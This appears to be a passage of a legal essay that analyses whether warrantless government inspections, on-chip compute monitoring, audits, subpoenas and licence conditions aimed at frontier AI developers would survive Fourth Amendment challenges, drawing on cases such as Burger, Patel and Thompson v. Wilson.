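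Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption can't create an expectation of privacy because decrypting a message is like translating it, and translation has never been a search. Lu responds that people can learn a language but can't guess a modern key. She seems right. After *Chatrie*, though, a developer may not need the encryption argument, because the majority's remarks about stored documents didn't depend on encryption.

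The best reply to Lu is that regulators may not need to look inside the encrypted files. She accepts that the amount of computing a customer uses is probably unprotected, so her objection would not defeat a law that required only totals. But as she points out, regulators can't use totals to distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one of the same size. They could use the totals to decide which developers to question, then seek the other information they need from those developers directly.

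### Monitoring devices on chips

If a law made a developer attach a monitoring device to chips it already owned, this would be a search under *Jones*, at least if the device sent information to the government. The answer is less clear if manufacturers had to build the monitor in before selling the chips. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), agents hid a radio beeper in a can of ether, with the seller's consent, before a suspect bought it. The Supreme Court held that the sale was not a search but that tracking the beeper inside a private house was. A court might treat monitoring inside a data centre closed to the public the same way.

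Lu suggests that a chip could report only how much computing it did and where, which would limit the intrusion. A developer with its own data centre would still have a stronger claim than one that rents, because it has not given these figures to a cloud provider, so the third-party doctrine would be much harder to apply. *Thompson v. Wilson* concerns whether the government may track a business continuously without a warrant. The answer depends on the exception for closely regulated industries and its Burger test.

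### Audits by private firms

The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict a private firm acting on its own. If a developer hires an auditor for commercial reasons and the auditor finds and reports a dangerous flaw, officials can examine what the auditor already found, but looking further may count as a government search.

But a legislature can't avoid the amendment just by having a private firm do the inspection. In *Skinner*, federal rules required private railways to test workers after serious accidents and allowed them to do so after some lesser incidents. The Court held that even the optional tests were government searches, because the government had removed legal obstacles to them, encouraged them and claimed a right to the results. By this reasoning, an auditor who inspects a developer's private systems because a statute like Illinois's requires it is probably acting for the state.

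The state's best counter-argument is that the railways were testing other people, whereas a developer hires its own auditor and can negotiate how the work is done. If the auditor sends the state only a short conclusion, the audit looks more like a required report than an inspection. That would help the state show that the audit was reasonable, but it is less likely to show that there was no search, especially if the developer faces a fine for refusing the auditor access.

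Audits under the September accord are less like the tests in *Skinner*, because the six companies agreed to them and no statute punishes a refusal. A company that later wanted to withdraw could argue that the White House had pressed it into agreeing, but it would need evidence of real pressure, such as a threat to its government contracts.

### The rights of chatbot users

A developer's servers also hold its users' conversations, and the users may have their own rights in them. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) found in May that federal courts had apparently not decided whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chat histories. *Chatrie*, decided in June, makes it much more likely that they do, because a private conversation with a chatbot resembles the emails and documents that the majority mentioned. *Hey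 You, Get Out of My Cloud Data!* would also give users a property claim, based on the right to exclude others from their data.

Investigators already get warrants for some of this material. In September 2025, federal authorities obtained a warrant that required OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user whom they could describe only by his prompts. The Stored Communications Act, a federal statute, also limits when the government can demand stored communications from many online services.

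A developer generally can't base its own Fourth Amendment claim on its users' privacy rights in their conversations with a model. It can object that a demand for its logs intrudes on its own business records, but it may lose that argument where a user with a stronger privacy claim would win. The developer's consent to hand over the logs doesn't necessarily settle the users' claims. An agency that wants to know how a model behaves could avoid most of these problems by writing its own prompts. Using real conversations with the names removed is less safe, because the first records that Google handed over in *Chatrie* had no names attached and the majority did not exempt them.

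## The exception for closely regulated industries

Officials normally need a warrant to search a business, or must at least give the owner a chance to contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker (precompliance review). They may need neither in a closely regulated industry, which is one so heavily supervised that business owners can't expect much privacy from inspectors. No court appears to have decided whether frontier AI is such an industry. If it is, a statute could allow unannounced inspections of a developer's data centre and penalise the developer for refusing entry.

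The exception covers only administrative searches, which officials conduct to enforce a regulatory scheme and not to gather evidence of ordinary crime. Six Supreme Court cases define the exception. In *Johnson v. Smith*, the federal appeals judge Hartz (2024) reviewed all six before applying the exception to a dog kennel.

### The Supreme Court's six cases

In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), a federal tax agent who was a guest at a New York caterer's party noticed a possible violation of the liquor tax laws. Agents later asked the company's president to open a locked storeroom. When he refused, one of them broke the lock, and they took bottles they suspected had been illegally refilled. The Court held that Congress could allow inspections of liquor businesses without a warrant, because it had done so in 1791, the year the states ratified the Fourth Amendment, and English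 and colonial laws had done so earlier. But it found that the agents had acted unlawfully, because the statute let the government fine an owner who refused entry but did not let agents break in.

*United States v. Biswell* (1972) extended the exception to gun dealers. A pawnshop owner with a federal licence to sell sporting weapons unlocked his gun storeroom after an agent told him that no warrant was necessary, and the agent found two sawn-off rifles that the licence didn't cover. The Court conceded that gun regulation had a shorter history than liquor regulation, but upheld the search because inspections were crucial to tracing weapons and had to be frequent and unannounced to work. A dealer who accepts a federal licence also knows that inspectors will come, and the government sent every dealer a copy of the rules each year.

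The government then tried to extend this reasoning to nearly every workplace. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a federal safety inspector wanted to inspect an electrical and plumbing business that nobody had complained about. The government argued that the business was closely regulated because federal wage and hours laws applied to it. The Court disagreed because those laws applied to all businesses engaged in interstate commerce. It described liquor and guns as "relatively unique circumstances".

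*Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) concerned a stone quarry whose president turned away a federal mine inspector. The statute required at least four inspections a year of underground mines and two of surface mines, and it set out the safety standards in detail. If an owner refused entry, the inspector could not force his way in, and the government had to ask a court for an injunction. The Court upheld the scheme. The quarry company objected that federal regulation of quarries had begun only in 1966, but the Court replied that the main test is how pervasive and regular the regulation is. If only old schemes counted, it reasoned, the government could never inspect a dangerous new industry such as nuclear power without a warrant.

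In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers inspected a junkyard that dismantled cars for parts. The owner lacked the required licence and records, and serial numbers showed that some of the vehicles and parts were stolen. New York's statute was less than ten years old, and its inspection clause had been in force for only three years. The Court still upheld the inspection. It treated car dismantling as a new branch of the junk trade, which the city had been inspecting for at least 140 years, and noted that 38 other states had similar statutes.

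The Court's most recent decision on the exception, *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), went against the government. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. Hotels also had to hold licences, collect taxes, post their rates and meet sanitary standards, but the Court said that if such general rules were enough, almost any business would qualify for the exception. Over the previous 45 years, it had applied the exception to only four industries (liquor, guns, mines and junkyards). It said that hotels, unlike those industries, pose no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare".

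### The threshold question and the Burger test

A government that relies on the exception must prevail on two questions. The first is whether the industry is closely regulated. Hartz lists four factors for deciding this: the history of warrantless inspections in the industry, how extensive and intrusive the rules are, whether other jurisdictions have similar schemes, and whether the industry would threaten public welfare if unregulated.

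The government must then pass the Burger test, which has three parts:

1. A substantial government interest lies behind the regulatory scheme.
2. Warrantless inspections are necessary to further the scheme.
3. The inspection programme is certain and regular enough to substitute for a warrant. It has to tell owners that the inspections are lawful and what they cover, and it has to limit the inspectors' discretion.

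New York's junkyard inspection law met all three requirements in *Burger*. Car theft had increased, and junkyards were the main market for stolen vehicles and parts. Stolen parts moved through the yards quickly, so inspections had to be unannounced. The law allowed inspections only during business hours and only of records, vehicles and parts.

In *Patel*, the Court said that the Los Angeles ordinance would have failed the second and third parts of the test even if hotels had been closely regulated. Officers who feared that a hotel would falsify its register could get a warrant without telling the hotel, or guard the register while a judge considered the matter. The ordinance also did not limit which hotels an officer could choose or how often he could come back.

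### What lower courts have added

Lower courts have applied the exception much more broadly than the Supreme Court, extending it to commercial trucks, massage parlours, underground petrol tanks and day-care centres in private homes. A federal appeals court's rulings bind only the courts in its own region, called a circuit, so a developer's rights could depend partly on where it is sued or inspected.

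The circuits disagree about whether an industry must be dangerous to count as closely regulated. According to Hartz, the Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits treat danger as one factor among several, while the Eighth seems to require it. The circuits also differ in how broadly they define an industry. The Eighth Circuit held that a rancher's dump truck belonged to the closely regulated trucking industry, although the truck was exempt from most of the rules. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit refused to treat charter fishing boats, which carry paying customers, as part of the commercial fishing industry. The court set aside a federal rule requiring GPS trackers on charter boats because the rule violated administrative law, and said only that the rule very likely violated the Fourth Amendment too.

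*Johnson v. Smith* also depended on how the court defined the industry. Scott Johnson trains other people's bird dogs on his homestead in Kansas, where a statute let officials inspect his kennel without notice or a warrant. Kansas wanted the court to define the industry as all businesses that house pets. Judge Hartz limited it to boarding and training kennels, because the state licensed them separately and because the dogs' owners already had a strong interest in how Johnson treated the animals. By his count, 34 states regulated pet businesses of some kind, but only nine allowed routine surprise inspections of kennels like Johnson's. The Tenth Circuit reversed the dismissal of the case and sent it back for the trial court to examine the facts.

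Johnson won in June 2025, after a trial without a jury. In the judgment, reproduced in animallaw.info's *Johnson v. Smith* (2025), the court held that these kennels are not closely regulated and that Kansas would have failed the first two parts of the Burger test even if they were. Kansas had conceded that running a kennel isn't inherently dangerous. Its inspectors had been able to seek administrative warrants since 2012 but never had, although a Kansas judge can issue a search warrant in 15 minutes or less. The court barred routine surprise inspections of these kennels and barred the state from making a licence conditional on consent to such inspections.

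A New York appeals court was more favourable to inspectors in *Super Smoke N Save LLC v. N.Y. State Cannabis Control Board*, a challenge by shops that sell hemp products. On 11 June 2026 it allowed New York City's sheriff to resume searching such shops without a warrant, as Bloomberg Law's *NYC Sheriff Can Again Conduct Warrantless Hemp Shop Searches* (2026) reported. The shops' lawyer complained that the court had turned an exception for regulatory compliance into a means of avoiding the Constitution in criminal enforcement. That argument has some force, but it is hard to win because *Burger* upheld a search that police officers carried out and that led to a prosecution. An AI inspection law would still be safer if it sent technical staff from a civilian regulator instead of FBI agents.

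The dispute most like an AI case is probably Wheely's challenge to New York City's trip-reporting rules. Since 2017, the city has required for-hire car companies to report the time, driver and location of every trip. Wheely, a ride-hailing company that wants to compete on privacy, sued to block the rules and lost in a federal trial court on 10 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules*, 2026). The court held that the trade was closely regulated because the city controls almost every part of it, from the ownership of the companies to their contracts with drivers, and because the trade poses risks to the public. Its second reason for ruling against Wheely was that companies could challenge the rules in state court before facing a penalty.

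Wheely has appealed to the Second Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports the company and objects that many of the city's rules, such as fingerprinting owners, are ordinary conditions of holding a licence. If the amount of regulation alone were enough for the exception to apply, the Chamber argues, nearly every industry would qualify. Wheely (2026) adds that its trade is not "intrinsically dangerous". A ruling for the city would help any regulator that wanted continuous access to a company's digital records. It would help less with AI, because the city has far more rules for car companies than any American government has for AI developers.

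### Minute-by-minute tracking of lobster boats

The most important recent ruling for continuous monitoring is about GPS trackers on lobster boats. Maine requires lobstermen with federal permits to keep a tracker on their boats that reports the boat's position whenever it is in the water, even on personal trips. The state adopted the rule in 2023 to comply with a plan by a commission of Atlantic coastal states. The commission wanted better data on lobster stocks, better enforcement offshore, and fewer right whales caught in fishing lines.

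The tracker takes a reading once a minute while the boat is moving and once every six hours while it is docked, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition*. A boat that moves for ten hours a day produces about 600 readings. The commission chose one reading a minute because with less frequent readings it could not distinguish fishing from travelling or estimate how many traps a boat had set.

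Frank Thompson, a lobsterman, argued that the tracking was an unreasonable search. The First Circuit ruled against him in *Thompson v. Wilson* on 18 November 2025. A judge with the same surname wrote the opinion, Thompson (2025). Maine had conceded that the tracking was a search. The lobstermen had conceded in the trial court that their industry was closely regulated, and had agreed that Maine had a substantial interest in regulating it. Frank Thompson tried to withdraw the concession about the industry on appeal, but the court refused to let him.

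He then argued that a search could pass the Burger test and still be unreasonable. Judge Thompson found no case that supported this. In her view, the test already accounts for the owner's reduced privacy, so a search that passes it is reasonable.

The main dispute was over the word "necessary" in the second part of the test. Frank Thompson said that constant tracking wasn't necessary, because Maine could have tracked boats only in federal waters or taken readings less often. The court rejected this argument, saying that the government has to show that it needs to search without a warrant, but the method it chooses only has to serve its interest reasonably well. Thompson's alternatives would have been warrantless searches too. The court also accepted that letting lobstermen switch the trackers on and off, or report their own positions, could distort the data.

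On the third part of the test, the court admitted that constant tracking was unlike any inspection programme that courts had examined before. In the court's view, the search never stops while the boat is in the water, but it involves no discretion that could be abused, because the tracker records only time and position and does so for every boat. The lack of a time limit didn't matter to the court, because lobstermen can haul their traps at almost any hour. It compared their boats with trucks, which inspectors must be able to stop at night because drivers with something to hide would otherwise travel only then.

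ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman who opposes* (2026) reported that about 1,200 Maine lobstermen hold the federal permits that bring them under the rule. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 5 October 2026. The refusal leaves the ruling in force in the First Circuit but doesn't mean the justices agree with it. Maine had given them reasons to decline that were unrelated to tracking. Frank Thompson was relying on a trespass argument he hadn't made in the appeals court, and both sides had conceded important points.

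Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* warns that the decision gives any agency a model for tracking businesses continuously, with no judge involved and no end date. This seems right for industries that courts already class as closely regulated. It overstates the ruling for other industries, because the challengers conceded that lobster fishing qualified and Maine never had to prove it. The court also left open, in a footnote, whether *Patel* changed the standard for closely regulated industries. An AI developer that didn't make the same concession could therefore argue that its industry isn't closely regulated.

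### Is frontier AI a closely regulated industry?

An argument that it is needs something like the following premises.

1. *Frontier AI is an industry of its own.* This is probably true. The state laws described earlier cover only the most capable models, so legislatures have already separated frontier developers from other software companies, much as Kansas separated training kennels from pet shops. The government needs this premise, because "software" or "computing" would be nearly as broad as the category the Court rejected in *Barlow's*. But it could exclude some companies that the government wants to inspect. A cloud provider that only rents out chips, or a company that adapts someone else's model, could argue that it is in a different trade, as the charter boats did.

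2. *The industry is dangerous.* The government's case is stronger here than on any other factor. A developer would say that most people use its model for harmless things such as writing emails, and that a model is no more dangerous in itself than a hotel. But a junkyard isn't especially dangerous in itself either, and the Court was satisfied with evidence that junkyards made car theft pay. The reasoning that helped the kennel would not help a developer much. Dog owners can take their business elsewhere if a trainer mistreats their dogs, whereas the people whom a model might help someone to attack are often not its customers.

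The government would still need evidence, and Congress could supply much of it. In *Dewey*, the Court had no separate findings about stone quarries, but it treated Congress's decision to include them in a mine safety statute as equivalent to a finding that quarrying was dangerous.

3. *The industry has a history of warrantless inspection, or is new enough not to need one.* Frontier AI has no such history, and it can't borrow one as car dismantlers borrowed from junk shops, because the wider software industry has none to lend. The government would have to rely on what the Court said about nuclear power in *Dewey*.

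That remark is helpful, but it was only an illustration in a case about a quarry. Nuclear power is also an imperfect comparison, because private companies needed a federal licence to run a reactor from the start, whereas the large AI developers began by releasing models without needing anyone's approval. They could say that the usual justification for the exception, that a company chose to enter a heavily supervised trade, doesn't apply to them. The government's best reply is that people quarried stone long before 1966, and the Court allowed inspections anyway.

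When regulation begins may also matter. The Kansas trial court asked whether kennels were a new industry when the state began to regulate them in 1991, not whether they were growing at the time of the trial. Under that test, Congress could call frontier AI a new industry much more easily if it began regulating in 2027 than if it waited until 2045.

4. *The existing rules are dense enough to put developers on notice of inspections.* This premise is false today. Only California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws, compared with the 38 other states in *Burger* and the nine that were too few in *Johnson*. The reporting and audit duties in those three laws wouldn't lead a developer to expect officials at the door, and federal testing before release is voluntary.

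Developers also have to obey privacy, employment, tax and other laws, but after *Patel* a court is unlikely to count these as close regulation, because they apply to many other businesses. Hartz goes further and holds that even a long list of rules written for one trade isn't enough unless the rules make it clear to owners that unannounced inspections will follow.

5. *Congress can create the status by passing a new statute.* The cases point in different directions, and the future of AI inspections depends largely on how courts reconcile them.

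*Biswell* and *Dewey* suggest that Congress can bring a new industry within the exception by statute. In both cases, the Court relied heavily on Congress's judgment about the dangers of the trade, and in *Dewey* it said that a long history of regulation wasn't essential. *Burger* allowed inspections under a clause that was only three years old.

*Barlow's* and *Patel* suggest that Congress can't bring an industry within the exception just by saying so. The statute in *Barlow's* expressly authorised the inspection, but the Court still required a warrant. Hartz reads *Patel* to mean that a court must leave the disputed inspection clause aside when it decides whether an industry is closely regulated, because otherwise the clause would justify itself. He quotes a Third Circuit decision about producers of sexually explicit material, in which the court doubted that the government could lower a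 trade's expectation of privacy "by simply mandating those inspections", especially if the trade existed long before the rule.

The cases are easier to reconcile if the test is what the statute contains apart from its inspection clause. Congress can't turn an ordinary trade into a closely regulated one just by adding a sentence about inspections. It probably can do so by writing detailed safety rules for a narrow and dangerous trade and providing inspections to enforce them, as it did for mines. Under this test, the government would have a good case if the rest of the statute included licences, technical standards, record-keeping duties and penalties, but not if it included little more than a duty to publish a safety plan.

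Under the law as of December 2026, a court would very likely hold that frontier AI is not closely regulated. The technology's danger favours the government, and its newness might excuse the lack of a history of regulation, but there are too few rules, and too few states have them. If an agency sent inspectors into the hypothetical developer's data centre without a warrant and without giving the developer a chance to object first, it would probably lose in court.

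A future federal licensing statute would more likely than not bring AI developers within the exception, at least those building the largest models. The statute would need findings about specific dangers, standards detailed enough for a developer to know what inspectors will check, and a narrow definition of who needs a licence. A federal law would also largely answer the objection that few states regulate AI, because under Hartz similar schemes can exist either at federal level or in the great majority of states.

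Of the three proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act would give the government the weakest basis for treating AI as a closely regulated industry, since it sets no binding safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which is closer to the licences in *Biswell* and *Burger*. The SAFE AI Act draft would regulate developers most heavily. But if the crossing-out approach is right, its most intrusive feature, placing government evaluators inside companies, wouldn't count towards closely regulated status, and the sponsors would need to rely on the draft's other duties.

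### Surprise visits under the Burger test

Even if Congress passed a strong licensing statute and a court accepted that frontier AI is closely regulated, the government would still have to meet all three parts of the Burger test for each kind of inspection it wanted.

Surprise visits to an office or data centre should easily satisfy the first part, because preventing cyberattacks or the theft of model weights is plainly a substantial interest. But Hartz requires factual support for the claim that regulating this particular industry would help. Kansas failed to meet this requirement because it could show cruelty to animals in general but very little at training kennels. An AI regulator could meet it with test results showing what frontier models can do.

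The second part is much harder. Some violations at a data centre would be difficult to hide in the time it takes to get a warrant, as the neglect of a dog would be. A developer can't easily disguise a training run that has occupied thousands of chips for weeks, or quickly rebuild weak physical security. But even where warrants are issued as fast as in Kansas, an engineer could remove the evidence of other violations first, by deleting a log or switching a safeguard back on.

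Developers would answer that the inspector can get the warrant before arriving. In *Barlow's*, the Court noted that judges can issue warrants without telling the business, so the visit is still a surprise. Hartz puts the burden on the government to show that such warrants wouldn't work, or that so many owners would refuse entry that getting them would be impractical.

An AI regulator would struggle to show the second of these, because there are few frontier developers. If a statute covered ten companies and allowed one surprise visit to each every month, inspectors would need at most 120 warrants a year for the whole country, and fewer if some companies let them in without one. The dissent in *Patel* raised the burden of getting warrants for all the hotels in Los Angeles, and even that didn't persuade the majority.

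*Dewey* is the government's best authority on this point. There the Court deferred to Congress's judgment that requiring warrants could seriously frustrate mine inspections. Courts that follow *Dewey* might accept a similar finding about AI, but courts that follow Hartz would want evidence from practice, which a new regulator won't have. Courts in the Tenth Circuit would therefore probably reject surprise visits without a warrant, and courts elsewhere might too.

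The third part depends on drafting, and there are good models. The mine statute fixed a minimum number of visits a year. Kansas's kennel rules, which satisfied the trial court on this part, set a range of months between inspections, with a shorter range for kennels that had recently failed. They also limited visits to weekdays between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. unless both sides agreed otherwise. An AI statute could set similar limits and list what inspectors may examine, such as security controls, chip inventories and the logs that the statute requires. A clause that let any official inspect any developer at any time would have the same defect as the Los Angeles ordinance.

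### Continuous monitoring under the Burger test

Monitoring would satisfy the first part for the same reasons, and it is more likely than surprise visits to satisfy the second. A judge can authorise one visit to one building fairly easily, but seeking a separate warrant for each reading is much less practical when a device reports every minute.

A developer could suggest that a single warrant cover a month of monitoring, or that it keep the records itself and hand them over when asked. Under the reasoning in *Thompson*, self-reporting is a weak alternative if it could distort the data, and a developer that wanted to hide a large training run would have a reason to distort it. The monthly warrant is a better alternative. Frank Thompson never argued that Maine could have used warrants, so his case doesn't show how a court would respond to that argument.

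The third part depends on what the monitor records. A meter on each chip that reported only how much computing the chip had done, and where, would closely resemble the lobster trackers. It would treat every licensed developer alike and collect a narrow, predictable kind of data, and officials would not control when it ran. Data centres run day and night, so the lack of a time limit should not make the meter fail this part. A regulator in the First Circuit that had won the threshold question could defend such a meter with some confidence.

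Software that copied every prompt and answer to a government server would be much harder to defend. It would record nearly everything the model did, whereas the First Circuit stressed that the trackers did not record everything that happened on board. It would also collect the conversations of millions of users, who never entered a closely regulated trade.

Unlike a tracker, resident evaluators such as those in the SAFE AI Act draft decide what to look at next, which brings back the discretion that the First Circuit was glad to see removed. Congress could reduce that discretion by specifying which models they test, which tests they run and which systems they may enter, but good evaluators often need to follow up unexpected findings. Giving them more freedom to do so would make the statute less like a warrant.

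Even a simple meter might leave officials some discretion. Both sides in *Thompson* treated the search as happening when the tracker collected the data, not when an official later looked at it, and the court applied the test on that basis. It noted that the Seventh Circuit had taken a different view in a case about electronic logs in trucks. If a court held that officials search a developer when they examine its stored readings, the statute would also need rules on who may examine them, when and for what purpose.

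## Warrants, subpoenas and consent where no exception applies

If a court decides that frontier AI is not a closely regulated industry, a regulator can still enter a developer's data centre with a warrant or demand records with a subpoena. Congress can also make inspection a condition of something the developer wants, such as a licence. These routes differ more in how long the developer can delay the regulator, and who loses money in the meantime, than in what the regulator may eventually see.

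### Administrative warrants

Roland Camara refused to let a San Francisco housing inspector into his flat without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant. Eight years earlier, it had allowed such inspections without one, partly because it assumed that inspectors would otherwise need as much evidence as the police. The Court now required only an administrative warrant, which is a judge's permission for a regulatory inspection, granted on neutral criteria without evidence of a violation. San Francisco could get one by showing that Camara's flat met reasonable standards for choosing what to inspect, such as a building's age or the time since the last visit.

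*Barlow's* applied the same standard to workplaces. A judge could approve a safety inspection if officials had picked the business under a general plan based on neutral information, such as how many people work in each trade. Three dissenting justices objected that the majority was diluting the warrant clause, as Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* recounts. Their objection has some force, because the Fourth Amendment forbids warrants without probable cause, and a general plan is not evidence about any particular business. But the procedure does give the business some protection, because a judge checks before the visit that the inspectors have legal authority, haven't singled the business out, and have specified what they want to see.

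An AI regulator could meet this standard easily. Its plan might cover every company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and schedule two visits a year on random dates. The judge would not have to believe that any of the models was dangerous. Including every such company would remove most of the discretion that worried the Court in *Barlow's*.

Judges can issue these warrants without telling the company, so the regulator loses some time but can still arrive unannounced. In *Barlow's*, the Court expected most businesses to let inspectors in without a warrant, and the Labor Department had not shown that refusals were widespread. The Court conceded that its ruling might encourage more businesses to refuse. AI developers have valuable secrets and full-time lawyers, so they may well refuse more often than a plumbing firm like Barlow's. But if they refused one in twenty of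 the 120 surprise visits a year assumed earlier, the regulator would need only six warrants a year.

The time a judge takes varies widely. The Kansas judge took 15 minutes, while a federal judge in Texas spent 20 days on an application in May 2025 and then refused it. A developer that receives a warrant may add days or weeks by refusing to obey it and asking the judge to cancel it, but it risks punishment for contempt of court.

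In the Texas application, the government asked to search the locked rooms of a business for people without lawful immigration status, and to investigate whether the business made a practice of employing them, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. The government relied on a 1981 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, approving an administrative warrant for an immigration raid on a restaurant. Magistrate Judge Andrew Edison found that the law had changed too much since then. Congress introduced civil and criminal penalties for employers who hire unauthorised workers in 1986, so he considered the search "inherently criminal". He also objected that the government wanted to look anywhere in the business for anyone who fitted the description, and he held that administrative warrants can't authorise the seizure of people at all. In June, he refused a second, similar application.

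The existence of criminal penalties probably doesn't by itself make an inspection criminal. The workplace safety statute in *Barlow's* has criminal penalties for wilful violations that kill a worker, and judges still issue administrative warrants under it. If such penalties were enough, an AI statute that punished false safety reports with prison would lose the easier standard for those warrants. One magistrate judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but a developer could cite it whenever officials seem to be using a routine inspection to build a prosecution. The developer could also raise the judge's other objection, overbreadth, against an application to examine "all systems".

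A routine inspection can also become a criminal investigation. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), which concerned a suspicious fire in a furniture shop, the Supreme Court held that investigators who find probable cause of arson during an administrative inspection can use what they have found, but need a criminal warrant to return for more evidence to support a prosecution. An AI inspector who discovered that an engineer had falsified test logs would be in the same position.

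### Subpoenas and the chance to object

A subpoena orders a company to produce records or testimony but doesn't let officials enter its premises, so it is easier to justify than an inspection. In *Donovan v. Lone Steer, Inc.* (1984), a labour official served a subpoena in the lobby of a North Dakota motel. The Supreme Court unanimously held that he needed no warrant because he had entered only a public area and the subpoena did not authorise a search of the rest of the motel.

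Courts require very little of an agency that issues a subpoena. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), newspapers refused to give the Labor Department their records on wages and hours, arguing that the department should first prove that the wage laws covered them. The Court held that an agency can investigate to find out whether a law applies, as long as Congress has authorised the inquiry and the records are relevant and not excessive. By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't refuse to disclose how much computing it had used because it claimed its model was below the 10^26 threshold.

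*United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950) went further. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to file reports showing that they were obeying an earlier court decree. The Court compared the commission to a grand jury, which can investigate whether the law is being violated "just because it wants assurance that it is not." The Court required only that the inquiry be within the agency's authority, that the demand not be too indefinite, and that the information be reasonably relevant.

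The salt producers had to write new reports, but an ordinary subpoena covers existing records. If the hypothetical developer has never tested whether its model can help design a pathogen, a subpoena for the results will produce nothing. The regulator would need either a statute that lets it order a new report or access to the model to run the test itself.

A company is entitled to precompliance review before it can be penalized for refusing. *Patel* required this for the hotel registers in Los Angeles. The neutral decision-maker can be an administrative law judge employed by the agency rather than a court. The Court expected few hotels to use the procedure because the grounds for objecting are so narrow.

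A Texas statute more than a century old lets the state's attorney general send a company a "request to examine" its records, and the company's managers must "immediately permit" the examination. A company that refuses can lose its right to do business in the state, and its managers can be jailed for up to 180 days. In March 2024, Attorney General Ken Paxton sent a request to Spirit AeroSystems, which makes the bodies of Boeing 737s, while investigating alleged manufacturing defects. He also asked for records on its diversity initiatives and pay. Spirit sued, and in October a magistrate judge struck down the statute, saying the decision "wasn't that hard" (Bloomberg Government's *Texas’ 100-Plus Year Investigatory Tool Ruled Unconstitutional* (2024)).

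On appeal, Paxton argued that he nearly always gave companies weeks to respond. In *Spirit Aerosystems v. Paxton*, Fifth Circuit judge Stephen Higginson (2025) rejected this argument because the extra time was a favour that Paxton could withdraw. He gave the example of Annunciation House, a charity that had received one day to comply. It went to court within that day, and Paxton responded by asking the court to shut the charity down.

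Paxton also argued that companies got their review when the state went to court to penalise them. Higginson replied that this review comes too late, because a company that loses is penalised without another chance to comply. Most companies would hand over the records rather than risk their existence in court. He cited an earlier Fifth Circuit case in which a Texas agency had violated a doctor's rights by threatening his licence unless he produced records immediately.

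The statute survived anyway because, while the appeal was pending, the Texas Supreme Court ruled that "immediately" could not be read literally and that companies could object under an ordinary rule of court procedure before any penalty applied. This cured the defect, so the Fifth Circuit set aside the judgment against Paxton and sent the case back. Courts might save an AI statute that doesn't provide for review in the same way, but its drafters could avoid the dispute by adding one sentence that lets a developer object within, say, ten days.

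The case also makes facial challenges to inspection statutes easier to win. Higginson followed *Patel* in judging whether the Texas law had any valid applications, and counted only searches that rely on the statute for their authority. Searches with a warrant, with consent or in an emergency don't count, because they would be lawful without the statute.

The appeal decision came 455 days after Paxton's first request. Not every subpoena takes this long, and Spirit had an unusually good objection. But most federal agencies can't punish a refusal themselves and have to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, so a determined company can delay for months even with a weak objection.

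### Consent as a condition of a licence

An inspection needs no warrant if the company agrees to it, and the government can encourage agreement by offering something in return. But under the unconstitutional-conditions doctrine, the government can't always make a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right, even if it could have withheld the benefit altogether.

The Supreme Court has developed the doctrine mostly in cases about speech and land. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), a city in Oregon would let the owner of a plumbing supply shop expand only if she gave up part of her land for flood control and a bicycle path. The Court required a real connection between such a condition and the purpose of the permit, and rough proportionality between the condition and the harm the project would cause. A licence for frontier models that required safety testing would easily meet the first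 requirement. Whether it met the second would depend on how much access the evaluators demanded.

A developer could also deny that it was receiving a benefit. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government had required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for it, and argued that they had accepted this by choosing to sell raisins. The Court held that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government can exchange for constitutional rights. It distinguished an earlier case about pesticide makers by remarking that "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A developer would say that selling access to software is as ordinary as selling raisins. That argument gets weaker as evidence of danger accumulates, because a model that can find ways into a power company's network is more like a dangerous pesticide than a healthy snack.

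There is less authority on conditions that require consent to searches. *Wyman*, which concerned home visits to a mother on welfare, favours the government, though Justia finds the majority's reasoning unclear and considers both of its apparent premises invalid under *Camara*. The Kansas ruling on dog kennels favours the developer, because the court barred the state from making a licence depend on consent to routine surprise inspections. A licence that requires scheduled testing of specified models is consistent with these cases, but one that requires consent to any search at any time would be much riskier legally.

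Contracts give the government more freedom, because no developer has to sell to it. The Defense Department could insist on testing a model before buying it. Its legal case would be weaker if it used the same contract to demand access to a research model it wasn't buying. In a 2013 decision on HIV/AIDS funding, the Supreme Court allowed Congress to control how groups used its money but not what they professed outside the funded programme, and a court might apply similar reasoning to searches.

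### Resident inspectors

Two industries already have government inspectors on site more or less permanently. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power reactors since the late 1970s. Its rules have long required operators to give them free office space and the same access as regular employees, and have forbidden staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. In slaughterhouses, Agriculture Department inspectors examine animals before slaughter and carcasses afterwards. A plant can't sell the meat as human food without the department's mark, so if the department withdraws its inspectors, production stops.

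The SAFE AI Act draft would put government evaluators in a similar position inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would both leave testing to independent verification organisations instead. Government evaluators may learn more, since they can watch a model develop and talk to the engineers. But the legal basis for their presence is weaker than at a reactor, where the operator accepts inspectors as part of its licence. Of the three bills, only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system.

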